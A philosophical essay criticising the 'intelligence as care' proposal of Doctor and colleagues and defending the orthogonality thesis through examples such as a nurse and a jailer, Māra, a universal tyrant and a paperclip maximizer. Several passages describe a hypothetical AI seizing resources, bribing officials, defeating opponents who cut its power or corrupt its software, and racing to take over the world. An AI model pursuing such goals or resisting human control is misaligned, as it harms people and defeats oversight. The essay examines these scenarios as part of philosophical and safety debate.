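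So no measure based on scope alone can distinguish benevolence from malice. The two agents can even share much of the same work, since both could use a list of possible plans ranked by the total welfare each would produce. The benevolent agent would choose the plan at the top and the malevolent agent the one at the bottom. Doctor and colleagues argue separately that a being bent on others' misery would have a less demanding project than a bodhisattva, but that argument concerns how much each would have to find out and change, not how far their goals extend.

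A more detailed measure would help only partly. Pezzulo and Levin already give the cone dimensions beyond space and time. If the measure also recorded which features of each cell matter to an agent, it would separate the clip-counter, whose goal depends on paperclips, from the benevolent agent, whose goal depends on welfare. The benevolent and malevolent agents would still get the same result, because both goals depend on welfare in every cell. Recording how complicated the goals are would make little difference, since a minus sign adds almost no complexity. To tell these two agents apart, the measure would have to record whether each aims to raise or lower welfare. It would then measure benevolence directly instead of inferring it from the breadth of the goal.

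The clip-counter is a small paperclip maximizer. If we extend its six cells to every place and time that a superintelligence could affect, its goals become as wide as those of any benevolent agent with the same reach, but it still has no concern for anyone. The extended machine is therefore a counterexample to the inference from wide goals to concern for others. It doesn't settle whether any agent could pursue such a goal with superhuman skill. If none could, the reason would have to be some fact about how minds work rather than the width of the goal.

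Levin's original framework does not rule out such agents. In 2019 he wrote that one can readily imagine artificial selves whose cones have "every possible shape", and that alien or engineered life forms could occupy "every conceivable corner" of the diagram. Being able to imagine such selves does not prove they are possible, but he did not suggest that the widest cones must contain any particular goals. His explanation of how cones grow also gives little reason to expect benevolent ones. He proposed that individual cells form larger selves out of a kind of greed for information, each connecting to its neighbours to predict its surroundings better.

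### The nurse and the jailer

The six cells show only what agents prefer. Doctor and colleagues also propose a mechanism by which an agent takes on others' stress, and it "only requires" sensors that face outwards.

Suppose a nurse and a jailer each look after someone who is comfortable at 21 degrees. Both already pay attention to that person's condition. They watch the thermometer, look for shivering and listen for complaints, and they control the heating. The nurse wants the room at 21 degrees and the jailer wants it at 5. At 13 degrees, each is 8 degrees from the target and has the same amount of stress in the technical sense, but the nurse turns the heating up and the jailer opens a window.

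The nurse's and jailer's loops are nearly mirror images. Let *T* be the room's temperature, between 5 and 21 degrees. The person in the room is 21 − *T* degrees short of comfort, and the nurse's stress equals that shortfall. The jailer's stress is *T* − 5. Within this range, each degree of warming relieves the prisoner and adds a degree to the jailer's stress, so his goal is the opposite of the nurse's. His sensors face outwards and may be more accurate than hers. If the room fell to 0 degrees, he would turn on the heating, and someone who saw only that might think he was kind.

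In *Empathy, Sympathy, Care* (1998), Darwall similarly argued that empathy, the ability to share or imagine another person's feelings, is compatible with indifference and even cruelty. A torturer, for example, needs some idea of what hurts to be effective.

Perhaps Doctor and colleagues mean that an agent adopts another being's set point as well as the reading, so that a prisoner's ideal of 21 degrees becomes the jailer's ideal too. That would make the jailer more like the nurse. But it is a much larger change than adding a sensor, and it still falls short of concern. People with severe hypothermia sometimes feel hot and try to undress. A system that had only adopted such a patient's target would help him take off his coat, whereas a nurse who wanted him to fare well would wrap him in blankets even as he complained.

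The same difficulty affects Sullberg's attempt to describe compassion in engineering terms. He says a system would need to stay steady whether or not it manages to relieve the stress it detects, rule out no class of beings in advance, and read the stress of those around it accurately. A calm jailer who watches every prisoner and knows exactly what each of them feels would have all three qualities. Only Sullberg's starting definition, "care toward suffering", excludes the jailer, and it already includes concern for others because he explains it as modelling their stress and working to relieve it.

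Sullberg also places the paperclip maximizer among the "near enemies" of compassion, a Buddhist term for states, such as pity, that look like compassion from the outside. He thinks the machine is too firmly fixed on one result. But the nurse at the bedside may be just as firmly fixed on keeping her patient alive. A jailer who revised his plans each morning to make his prisoners as miserable as possible that day would be more flexible without being any kinder.

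### Unmet set points and suffering

The hypothermic patient raises a problem for "stress" as well as for "care". Stress is a gap between how things are and some standard, but the standard changes from one passage to another. Doctor and colleagues measure the gap from an "optimal state" in their introduction and from a "desired state" later. In 2019 Levin measured it from "life-optimal conditions", those best for keeping an organism alive. For a healthy animal looking for food, the desired state and the life-optimal conditions may be nearly the same. But for a man addicted to heroin, another dose brings him closer to the state he desires and further from the conditions that would keep him alive.

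Doctor and colleagues then connect this gap with feeling. They describe minimising stress as minimising what is "essentially, unhappiness", which fits their translation of *duḥkha*. Yet they also find stress, or something equivalent to it, in a program's errors and in the negative rewards used to train AI. They credit particles with "nano-goals" too, such as a light beam's goal of reaching its target by the path that uses the least energy. A thermostat in an empty house with a broken boiler has an unmet set point, but probably nobody is suffering.

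Another paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, completes the substitution by summarising the 2022 proposal as the claim that an AI expands its cognitive boundary as it broadens "the range of suffering it seeks to address". This makes the argument sound moral from the start, because relieving suffering is usually good, whereas closing gaps between states and set points is good only when the set points are good.

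The difference affects what a compassionate person should do. Suppose a visitor to the prison wants to relieve as much stress as possible and counts everyone's stress equally. At 21 degrees, the prisoner's gap is 0 and the jailer's is 16. At 5 degrees, these are reversed, and at any temperature in between, the two gaps add up to 16. If stress is only distance from a set point, the visitor has no reason to prefer one of these temperatures to another. But if he wants to relieve suffering, he should warm the cell, because freezing is much worse than being disappointed about the temperature.

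A system can also close a gap in more than one way. Sullberg points out that in active inference (a theory of how organisms predict and control what happens to them), a system can change either the world or its expectations to make the two match. A captor who persuaded a prisoner to want a temperature of 5 degrees would close the gap without turning up the heating. The prisoner might still die of cold, despite having no unmet goal.

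One could defend the connection by saying that every unmet set point involves at least a little experience. Levin considers something close to this at the end of his 2019 paper, where he asks what it feels like to be a pancreas. He thinks an organ may have as much proto-consciousness as a simple network of neurons, though he does not claim that it has self-awareness in the human sense. He also allows that his model could be seen as a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Even if he is right, we could not tell from the size of a gap how bad it feels. A pancreas might be far from its ideal blood sugar and suffer much less than a person who is a few minutes late for her mother's funeral.

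### If "care" keeps its technical meaning

Doctor and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of equivocation. They say near the beginning of their paper that its main terms have special meanings, and they describe their aim as "pragmatic before philosophical". They want biologists, computer scientists and scholars of Buddhism to be able to talk to one another without translating everything into the vocabulary of one field. Scientists often redefine ordinary words. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, and her tired arms don't show that the physicist is wrong.

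Some of the related papers also indicate that they use "care" in a technical sense. In Pezzulo and Levin's phrase "functionally cares about", the adverb indicates that caring need not involve tenderness. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) applies loops of stress, care and intelligence to biological, technological and hybrid systems, which would be hard to do with the everyday meaning of "care".

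This reply works as long as the word keeps its technical meaning. The physicist can't conclude that a porter who stood still holding a suitcase deserves no wages, because wages depend on work in a different sense. We can test the claims about care in the same way, by reading "care" as striving throughout.

Much of the biology still holds. Levin can still compare a bacterium with a dog by the size of the goals they pursue, and describe cancer as a shrinking of the goals that cells work towards. The claim that compassion raises intelligence also holds, in a weaker form. If compassion is practical concern directed at others, an agent that begins to monitor and control more of other beings' states has usually widened its cognitive boundary, which counts towards its intelligence on the 2022 definitions. This applies equally to a nurse who takes on another ward and a jailer who takes on another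 cell block.

The moral advice fails if "care" is read in its technical sense. Doctor and colleagues suggest that the degree of care a being can show to those around it should guide what people owe it. A secret police force that followed every citizen day and night would show a great deal of care in that sense, so everyone would owe its members a great deal of consideration. The advice to create only beings with a large, outward-facing capacity for compassion would also allow a machine that did the same job more thoroughly.

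The hopes for AI have the same problem. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* proposes boundless care as part of the answer to the question "why should the AI care?" In the technical sense, any AI that works towards an objective already cares about something, so the question is too easy. The paper's claim that scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous may even be true in that sense. But it wouldn't reassure someone worried about a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, which would strive on an enormous scale.

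If "care" means concern throughout the argument, the moral advice still makes sense, because wanting powerful machines to have a large capacity for concern is sensible. But Doctor and colleagues want care to be common to all intelligent systems, and a bacterium following sugar has no concern for another's welfare. Neither does a program that classifies photographs of cats. They would need separate evidence that intelligence depends on concern, since their examples from simple organisms and learning programs show only that it depends on striving.

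They might answer that the two senses are ends of a continuum. They see no clean line in nature between cognitive and non-cognitive beings, and they are fascinated by how basic goals of self-preservation could have scaled up into care for the states of others. Concern for others presumably did grow out of simpler kinds of striving, since the first living things had no such concern. But even if it developed gradually, not everything that strives on a large scale will develop it. A fox cares for her cubs and takes an interest in the rabbits she hunts to feed them. Both attitudes grew out of simpler drives and depend on sensing the world around her, but her interest in the rabbits is not concern for them.

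## Are a universal tyrant and a universal tormentor narrower minds than a bodhisattva?

Doctor and colleagues saw that a goal could be vast without being kind, so they compare the bodhisattva with the universal tyrant and with Māra. If either is as great a mind as the bodhisattva, great intelligence does not require compassion. They argue that both are lesser minds than the bodhisattva, though for different reasons.

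### The tyrant's vow

The tyrant vows, "I shall subjugate everyone in time and space for my own pleasure". Doctor and colleagues grant that this sounds as universal as the bodhisattva's vow, but argue that its scope is limited because personal needs are intrinsically limited. Greed may feel infinite, yet when people spell out what they want, most of them name the same few things, such as pleasure, wealth and health. The tyrant likewise wants his own wishes granted, as almost anyone would. The bodhisattva promises to learn the needs of infinitely many different beings and respond creatively to each, so Doctor and colleagues conclude that her scope is truly infinite. They consider the wish to own everything in the universe, or to turn all universes into nothing, limited like the tyrant's, because it is easy to conceive how such wishes would proceed and where they would end.

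The tyrant's goal is narrower than the bodhisattva's if his only final goal is his own pleasure. Ruling everyone is then just a means to it, and his goal scope is no larger than his own life. He might give up the whole campaign if a drug gave him enough pleasure. But if he wants subjugation for its own sake, so that one free person on a planet he will never visit counts as a failure, his goal scope includes everyone, wherever and whenever they live, just as the bodhisattva's does. He would presumably enjoy his success, but that doesn't narrow his goal any more than the bodhisattva's gladness narrows hers.

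They also object that the tyrant tries to impose his own version of how things should be, but any agent with a goal does this to some extent. The bodhisattva wants all beings to flourish and awaken, and many of them may never have asked to awaken. The point about personal needs doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which values pleasure, wealth or health only as means to more paperclips.

### Māra's vow

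Māra is a harder case because he wants nothing for himself. Association for Insight Meditation's *Māra* describes him as the personification of death and the Buddhist counterpart of the Devil, and lists five kinds of Māra, some of which are not persons. Doctor and colleagues suggest that he has analogues in physics and mathematics, including entropy, inertia and the finite speed of light, which hold back anyone who tries to act. But entropy has no awareness of what it wears down, so we have to treat Māra as a mind if we want to compare his intelligence with a bodhisattva's.

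Doctor and colleagues give Māra a negative version of the bodhisattva's pledge: "Wherever there are beings, let me prevent their awakening!" They concede that he aims to detect and influence the state of every sentient being throughout space and time, and that his light cone seems to surpass those of agents with selfish goals. The tyrant wants something good for himself, while Māra wants nothing good for anyone. If Māra still has the larger cone, an agent can widen its cone by attending to others without any kindness.

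Doctor and colleagues answer that Māra seems to want only to maintain the status quo, in which beings keep suffering, while the bodhisattva is committed to endless transformation. A static wish, even a universal one, would involve far less measurement and modification than hers, so her intelligence should be superior. They put this cautiously, and the argument depends on whether maintaining the status quo is really easier than transforming it.

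### Variety and open-endedness

Both answers change what the cone measures. Measured by extent in space and time, the cones of Māra and of a tyrant who wants subjugation for its own sake are as large as the bodhisattva's, since reversing a goal doesn't change its scope. Doctor and colleagues distinguish the tyrant from the bodhisattva by the variety of needs each sets out to meet. They distinguish Māra from the bodhisattva by whether the work is open-ended, meaning that it keeps raising new problems. Work can have either property without the other. A customs officer may inspect a thousand kinds of cargo by the same routine, and a mathematician may study only prime numbers and never run out of new questions.

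Secretorum's *the asymmetry*, an essay that builds on the 2022 paper, makes the bolder claim that evil is boring as "a structural fact" because it contracts the light cone towards a single point, while goodness can expand it without limit. Yet it also accepts that Māra's malice is universal in scope, so the contraction must be a loss of variety or novelty rather than of extent. The essay quotes Simone Weil, who thought that real evil is monotonous, and Hannah Arendt, who thought that only the good has depth.

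These remarks may often be true of human wrongdoers. Secretorum also gives the example of Tolkien's Sauron, who cannot imagine motives other than domination and fear, and so never considers that his enemies might destroy the Ring. This illustrates well how malice can make someone stupid. But Sauron's failure of imagination costs him the war, so he had every reason to overcome it, and a cleverer Sauron with the same goal would have guarded the volcano where the Ring could be destroyed.

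It is fine to replace extent with a better measure. But variety and open-endedness support the link between intelligence and compassion only if they indicate how intelligent an agent is and are greater in kind agents than in unkind ones.

### Simple ends and difficult means

Checkmate can be defined in a sentence or two, and every player wants it in every game, yet people have studied chess for centuries without exhausting it. Doctor and colleagues themselves give a perfect chess player a care cone that covers every possible board. If always wanting checkmate doesn't shrink the player's cone, it is hard to see why always wanting obedience should shrink the tyrant's.

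A goal's complexity is often a poor guide to how hard it is to achieve. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A stamp collector who wants every item in a catalogue might need nine hundred pages to write down his goal, but he could achieve it with money, patience and no great intelligence.

The wish to turn all universes into nothing shows the same gap. Its end state is easy to conceive because nothing would exist, but nobody has any idea how to destroy even one universe. Doctor and colleagues call both the path and the end state easy, but only the end state is. They define intelligence as the sophistication with which an agent navigates a problem space, so by their own definition it lies in the path. They also expect an intelligent system to find a simpler solution than an unintelligent one would. A tyrant who found a simple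 way to subdue a galaxy would therefore deserve more credit for intelligence.

Researchers on AI safety make the same separation when they discuss the paperclip maximizer. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the maximizer's objective "profoundly simple" and treats gathering materials separately, as a means. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's recipe for building such an agent. If a system can work out how many paperclips different actions would lead to, someone can make it seek paperclips by connecting its answers to its motor output. The goal adds very little to this machine, since nearly all the difficulty lies in working out the answers. These would include how a government will respond when a factory drains a river and which ministers can be bribed.

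*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that agents with different end goals often share instrumental goals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximizer and a powerful bodhisattva might therefore learn similar things for a long time. Both would need to understand energy, materials and people, though for different reasons.

Making paperclips would also stop being routine if anyone resisted. If opponents cut the power to the machine's first factory, it would have to build its own generators. If they then corrupted its software, it would have to learn to predict their attacks while they learned to predict its defences. Each side's progress would give the other a new problem. The work might become dull once no opponents were left and every reachable atom was part of a paperclip, but by then the machine would have solved problems far beyond any human's ability.

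According to an article on Buddhistdoor, any system's intelligence grows if it seeks out stressful challenges, stays stable if it maintains the status quo, and diminishes if it avoids stress. This rule makes the problem worse for the 2022 argument. A paperclip maximizer that sets out to convert another star is seeking a challenge, so its intelligence should grow. The rule doesn't make Māra unintelligent either, since a vast intelligence that stayed stable would still be vast.

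### How much a tormentor needs to know

Keeping something the same can be hard work. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and it stays dry because engineers monitor the water, repair the dikes and run the pumps. Oddly, Doctor and colleagues treat this kind of effort as the source of intelligence in a cell but as a sign of limited intelligence in Māra.

How hard Māra has to work depends on what would happen without him. If no being ever came near awakening, he would have nothing to obstruct. But in the Mahāyāna picture, bodhisattvas are always helping beings towards awakening, and each new method they find gives him something new to obstruct. Doctor and colleagues have a point, because he can leave alone anyone who is in no danger of awakening, whereas the bodhisattva has to help them. He may therefore modify less than she does, but he has to measure almost as much, since he must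 watch everyone to know whom he can ignore.

Buddhist scriptures often show Māra's side adapting. In *Māra's Daughters*, an early discourse, his daughters Craving, Discontent and Passion try to seduce the Buddha. When he ignores them, they reflect that men's appetites vary, and each takes the form of a hundred girls. They then try women who have borne one child or two, middle-aged women and older women. Craving then asks whether he is grieving, has lost money or has done something shameful in the village. The daughters observe, form a hypothesis about their victim and change their approach when it fails, though someone who thinks evil is unimaginative could reply that they keep trying variations on one idea.

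Māra himself does better in texts on the perfection of wisdom. In Rangjung Yeshe Wiki's *Chapter XXI — (More of) Mara's Deeds*, he visits a bodhisattva disguised as a monk and foretells the name that the bodhisattva will have as a Buddha, which is the name the bodhisattva had already guessed in private. In the version in Wisdom Library's *Verses on the Perfection of Wisdom*, he also recites the bodhisattva's ancestry back seven generations. He does this to make the bodhisattva conceited. The trick would fail on anyone who hadn't been wondering about that name, so Māra needs to know this person's thoughts as well as a good teacher would.

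In 84000's *The Teaching of Vimalakīrti* (2017), the householder Vimalakīrti says that the māras who "play the devil" across innumerable universes are all bodhisattvas, who use the role to help beings develop. He says an ordinary person could no more harass a bodhisattva than a donkey could attack a wild elephant, and that "only one who is himself a bodhisattva" has the power to do it. This suits the intelligence-as-care proposal in one way, because the only beings capable of the role are compassionate. But it also implies that tormenting a bodhisattva takes a bodhisattva's abilities, which is hard to square with the claim that Māra's project demands far less. Scriptures are not evidence about how minds work, but they are relevant to this comparison because it takes its tormentor from scripture.

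A better defence of Doctor and colleagues is that ruining things is usually easier than making them work. Suppose a tutor wants all thirty pupils in a class to pass an exam, and a saboteur wants them all to fail. The tutor has to discover that one pupil panics at fractions and another can't read the board, while the saboteur can lock the exam hall without knowing anything about the pupils. For goals like these, the helper does need to know more.

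The saboteur's task is easier partly because he is less ambitious. He only wants the pupils to fail, and there are many ways to fail an exam. If he wanted each pupil to be as miserable as possible for as long as possible, locking the hall wouldn't be enough, because some would be glad to miss the exam. He would have to find out what each one dreads. Kind goals can also be easy to achieve. Someone who only wanted the pupils to have a pleasant afternoon could cancel the exam. A fair comparison would be between the greatest help and the greatest harm, and it is far from clear that the greatest harm takes less knowledge.

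### Whether serving everyone is a richer goal

Doctor and colleagues could give up the claim about difficulty and still say that the bodhisattva's goal is richer in itself, because she wants a different good for each of countless beings, while a tyrant or paperclip maximizer wants the same thing everywhere. Her goal would then contain more than theirs, however ingenious their methods.

To make the difference precise, suppose a kitchen can make eight dishes for a dinner with ten guests. One cook wants everyone to eat soup. There are eight possible goals of this kind, one for each dish, so identifying his takes three yes-or-no questions (2³ = 8). Another cook wants each guest to have her favourite dish. If any guest might favour any dish, there are 8¹⁰ possible combinations of favourites, or about a billion, and identifying the right one takes thirty questions (2³⁰ = 8¹⁰). The number of questions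 for the second cook's goal grows with the number of guests, while the number for the first cook's stays at three.

This difference is real, but a third cook, who wants each guest to have the dish she most detests, also needs the answers to thirty questions. The extra detail comes from treating the guests as individuals, which both the kind cook and the spiteful one do. The comparison with the soup cook shows only that a uniform goal has less detail than a tailored one.

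"Give each guest her favourite" is also as short an instruction as "give everyone soup". The detail is in the thirty answers, which are facts about the guests that the kind cook has to find out to carry out her instruction. The bodhisattva's drive, as Doctor and colleagues phrase it, is equally short: "Whatever may make them flourish, let them have it!" The bodhisattva's end is rich in the sense that achieving it depends on a great many facts about other beings. But the soup cook may need to know as many facts to find the means to his end. If one guest is allergic to celery, another is on a diet and a third isn't speaking to him, he has to learn about each of them before everyone eats the soup.

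Flourishing may be more complex than the word suggests, however. Nobody has managed to write down everything that makes a life go well, whereas an engineer can specify a paperclip in a page. If so, the bodhisattva's goal is richer even before she learns about any particular being, and an agent would need a fairly powerful mind just to understand it. But that would not give every powerful mind a reason to adopt her goal, since a mind that can understand a complex goal can also pursue a simple one. And a tormentor who wanted no one to flourish would need to understand flourishing just as well as she does.

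### Whether an infinite cone leaves any goals

Doctor and colleagues give the bodhisattva an infinite care cone, but they also remark that goals cease to exist once a care cone covers every possible state. Taken literally, this would mean that the bodhisattva, the most caring mind in their paper, has no goals.

Whether that follows depends on what it means for a state to be inside the cone. Imagine a traveller who would be equally content to end up in any town in the country. Every town is inside her cone if the cone contains the places she would accept. Another traveller has ranked every town from best to worst. Every town is inside his cone too, if the cone contains the places that matter to him, but he still has a destination. In the notation of the last section, where *U(w)* is a world's score under a goal, her *U* is the same for every world and his is not, so goals disappear only in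 her case.

The bodhisattva is like the traveller with the ranking. She is concerned with every state of every being, but she prefers the states in which they flourish. Similarly, the perfect chess player has a cone that covers every board but still prefers to win. On this reading, the remark about goals ceasing to exist is mistaken, or at least applies only to agents that like all states equally.

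The bodhisattva's limited physical cone restricts what she can reach, but that restriction would not give her a preference if she had none. This is so even though Doctor and colleagues write that without the limited cone she would be "pure perfection, transcendent of context".

Some Buddhists might accept that the goals disappear. Vimalakīrti tells a disciple that anyone interested in the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching, should take no interest in anything, and he counts even attachment to liberation as a taint of desire. The Buddhistdoor article likewise describes a bodhisattva's ultimate goal as complete and "stress-free" knowledge. Doctor and colleagues raise the possibility of dissolving one's goals, which they say dissolves the self, and offer the bodhisattva's enlargement of goals as an alternative. If enlarging goals infinitely also ends them, both approaches have the same result.

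The view that a bodhisattva has no goals may be good Buddhism, but the theory measures intelligence by goal size, and a mind with no goals can't be at the top of that scale. Doctor and colleagues do better to say that the bodhisattva ranks all possible states and wants the best of them for everyone. But Māra and the paperclip maximizer can rank all possible states too, so if the bodhisattva can have an infinite cone and keep her goal, they can as well.

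## Does intelligence as care refute the orthogonality thesis or change what intelligence means?

Doctor and colleagues could accept that Māra and the paperclip maximizer have goals as wide as a bodhisattva's and still deny that either is highly intelligent. If they mean that no mind with such goals could plan as well as a bodhisattva does, they are making a factual claim about minds. If they only mean that such a mind shouldn't be called "intelligent", Bostrom could agree and keep his other views.

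### What would refute the orthogonality thesis

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but admits that it is false if read literally. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that concern the agent's own intelligence and for goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't claim that an agent could switch freely between goals, or that it would keep the same goal as it grew more intelligent.

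The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, not how easy they are to build. Bostrom notes that people who knew how to build a superintelligence might still not find it easy to give it a goal that respects humans. Yudkowsky mentions a design that can care only about its own incoming signals and that nobody could easily rework to want diamonds in the outside world. This doesn't refute the thesis as long as some other design could want diamonds. To refute it, someone would have to show that certain goals are impossible for any agent above some level of intelligence.

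Yudkowsky's weak form holds that for any tractable goal, meaning one that an agent could work out how to achieve, some possible agent pursues it well. Making paperclips is tractable, unlike making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so the weak form implies that an agent that pursues paperclips well is possible. Only a proof that no such agent could exist would refute that implication.

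The strong form is easier to refute because it rules out any difficulty in wanting paperclips beyond that of making them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer needed a blind spot to avoid noticing how pointless its goal was, and the blind spot made it a worse planner. The strong form would then be false, though the weak form might still be true. Yudkowsky also counts any special trouble the agent has in keeping its goal, or in building successors that share it, as evidence against the thesis, because he wants the thesis to be true in practice and not by defining such difficulties away.

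In the comments on his page, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discuss how much less efficient a paperclip maximizer would have to be for the thesis to fail. Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximizer could think 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and roughly match its technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, which requires the gap to shrink to nothing as agents become more sophisticated, and he thinks 99 percent confidence in the thesis is far too high. But he doesn't think a small gap would matter much. In his rough model of two projects racing to take over the world, a 5 percent disadvantage in productivity lowers a project's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 48. If indifference to others made a mind slightly less efficient, the strong form would be false, but a paperclip maximizer would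 still be almost as dangerous.

### The case for the thesis

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, a mind could learn every fact about suffering and remain unmoved. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, a machine might want paperclips so badly that the desire overrode the belief. It might also be immensely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

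Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish being intelligent from being reasonable. A man cares about pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it. But the man might still be extremely good at getting what he wants. If he needed a painful operation, he could find the best surgeon, negotiate the price and schedule it for a Tuesday.

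Yudkowsky asks what would happen if aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them, and we wouldn't forget to eat while we worked. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions about which plans produce the most, and reach the same answers without any payment.

Suppose the aliens make the same offer to a bodhisattva, promising to cure one sick person for each paperclip she makes. She would devote all her intelligence to making paperclips, out of compassion. Now imagine a machine that makes the same plans but wants only the paperclips. Anyone who thinks this machine is impossible has to explain which of her plans it couldn't find. Her compassion might keep her going when the work became hard, but a strong enough desire for paperclips would keep the machine going too.

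Armstrong tries to show how agents with strange goals could exist. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that would be about as good as possible at earning rewards, whatever the rewards were for. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking something like it to design a machine that could run in our universe and would make as many paperclips as possible. If the design would work, such a machine is possible even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies that the machine is possible has to believe that this designer would fail despite unlimited time and intelligence, and that a human society with a strong motive, vast resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail too.

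Another of Armstrong's constructions combines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action, with a human-level AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The human-level AI asks the oracle about each of its options and chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips, so together they form a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who believes in intelligence as care might reply that any mind wise enough to answer these questions would refuse out of kindness. But an oracle that refuses still knows the answer, so the reply would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if a mind without compassion could not know it.

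Armstrong also points out that threatening a person with a gun can make her work hard towards almost any goal without making her less intelligent. A programmer could build the same kind of threat into a single machine, with a simple part that counts paperclips and is set to erase the intelligent part if there are too few.

The argument from the number of possible minds is weaker. Yudkowsky imagines a space of minds described by a million bits each. That allows 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim about all of them is false if even one is an exception. But the same reasoning suggests that some brilliant mind believes that two and two make five. Yudkowsky accepts that a doubter could reasonably take the argument to support only a very weak version of the orthogonality thesis. A commenter on his page compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations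 because there are so many whole numbers.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Someone could reject that view and still think benevolent goals are more likely than others.

Even if the orthogonality thesis failed, its failure might not favor benevolent goals. Christiano suspects that an agent with a complicated goal may have to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal, because more of its internal processing has to reflect its goal. He therefore thinks human values are more likely than paperclip-making to be an exception to the thesis.

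### What each side means by intelligence

Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning is informal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a similar idea a formula. They describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simpler environments. For example, if an agent's expected total reward is 0.8 in an environment whose shortest program is two bits long and 0.4 in one whose shortest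 program is five bits long, the two environments add 0.8/4 + 0.4/32 = 0.2125 to its score.

The formula doesn't restrict what the rewards are for. One environment might reward an agent for keeping a prisoner warm, as the nurse did, and another for keeping him cold, as the jailer did. The programs for these two environments would be about the same length, so the environments would have about the same weight. A bodhisattva who refused to freeze anyone would lose points in the second environment, and so would a paperclip maximizer that ignored rewards for anything but paperclips, because the formula counts only what an agent earns, even if it could have earned more.

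*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises Legg and Hutter for appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If we reject that appeal, we may want to weight environments differently, which may change how agents rank. But benevolence would affect the ranking only if we deliberately gave more weight to environments that reward it.

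Doctor and colleagues define intelligence in several ways, some very close to Bostrom's. They start with the ability to solve problems in some defined space, which they call relative and "in the eye of the beholder" because an observer has to choose the space. A paperclip maximizer could be extremely intelligent by this definition, and also by their definition based on stress relief, since each new paperclip relieves some of its stress in the technical sense.

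The conflict with the orthogonality thesis begins when Doctor and colleagues include an agent's goals in the definition of intelligence. In their conclusion, they write that the "scale and content" of what an agent measures, prefers and seeks define its cognitive sophistication. If content counts, an agent could become more or less sophisticated just by changing what it wants, without getting better or worse at planning. They don't give a rule for which content counts for more, though they clearly rank the bodhisattva's above the tyrant's.

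### The relabelling test

Suppose the locksmiths in a town agree to call someone a master locksmith only if he never opens a door without the owner's permission. No burglar in the town now counts as a master locksmith, but burglars can open doors as easily as before, so residents still have the same reason to lock their houses.

We can test a definition of intelligence in the same way. If someone says that intelligence requires benevolence, we can use "capability" for what remains without the benevolence, the ability to predict, plan and act effectively, and ask whether capability can be combined with any final goal. If it can, the orthogonality thesis is true of capability, and people who fear a paperclip maximizer have as much reason to fear it as before. If it can't, because planning itself somehow depends on benevolence, then the thesis is false whichever word we use.

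Yudkowsky makes the same point about a machine that can build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to collect its energy. If a machine can do this, it makes no practical difference whether a philosopher calls it intelligent or its aims reasonable. Armstrong goes further and says "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence". He thinks it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He also quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to become at chess before it started to feed the hungry. A chess computer knows nothing about hunger, so the question doesn't show what a mind with much broader knowledge would do. But it does suggest that the word "rational" makes the claim about a shared morality more persuasive than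 it should be.

The test also applies to people who defend the orthogonality thesis. The sceptical commenter on Yudkowsky's page complains that people can defend a true but useless version of the thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent could have, the thesis is true by definition and doesn't establish whether such an agent could have the goal of making paperclips. Its defenders therefore have to specify which goals they mean before checking which ones powerful agents can have. They also have to count the ability to keep a goal as part of "capability", since an agent that keeps losing its goals won't accomplish much.

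Dung says in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs specific final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. The link that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* draws between learning and an organism's needs may show that learning requires goals of some kind, but that would not refute the thesis, which already assumes that agents have goals. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn all the abilities of a superintelligence whatever its goal.

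### When it makes sense to redefine intelligence

People often have good reasons to give an old word a new meaning. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday word once included whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them because they could make many more generalizations about the narrower group. This change in meaning gave no reason to expect whales to behave differently.

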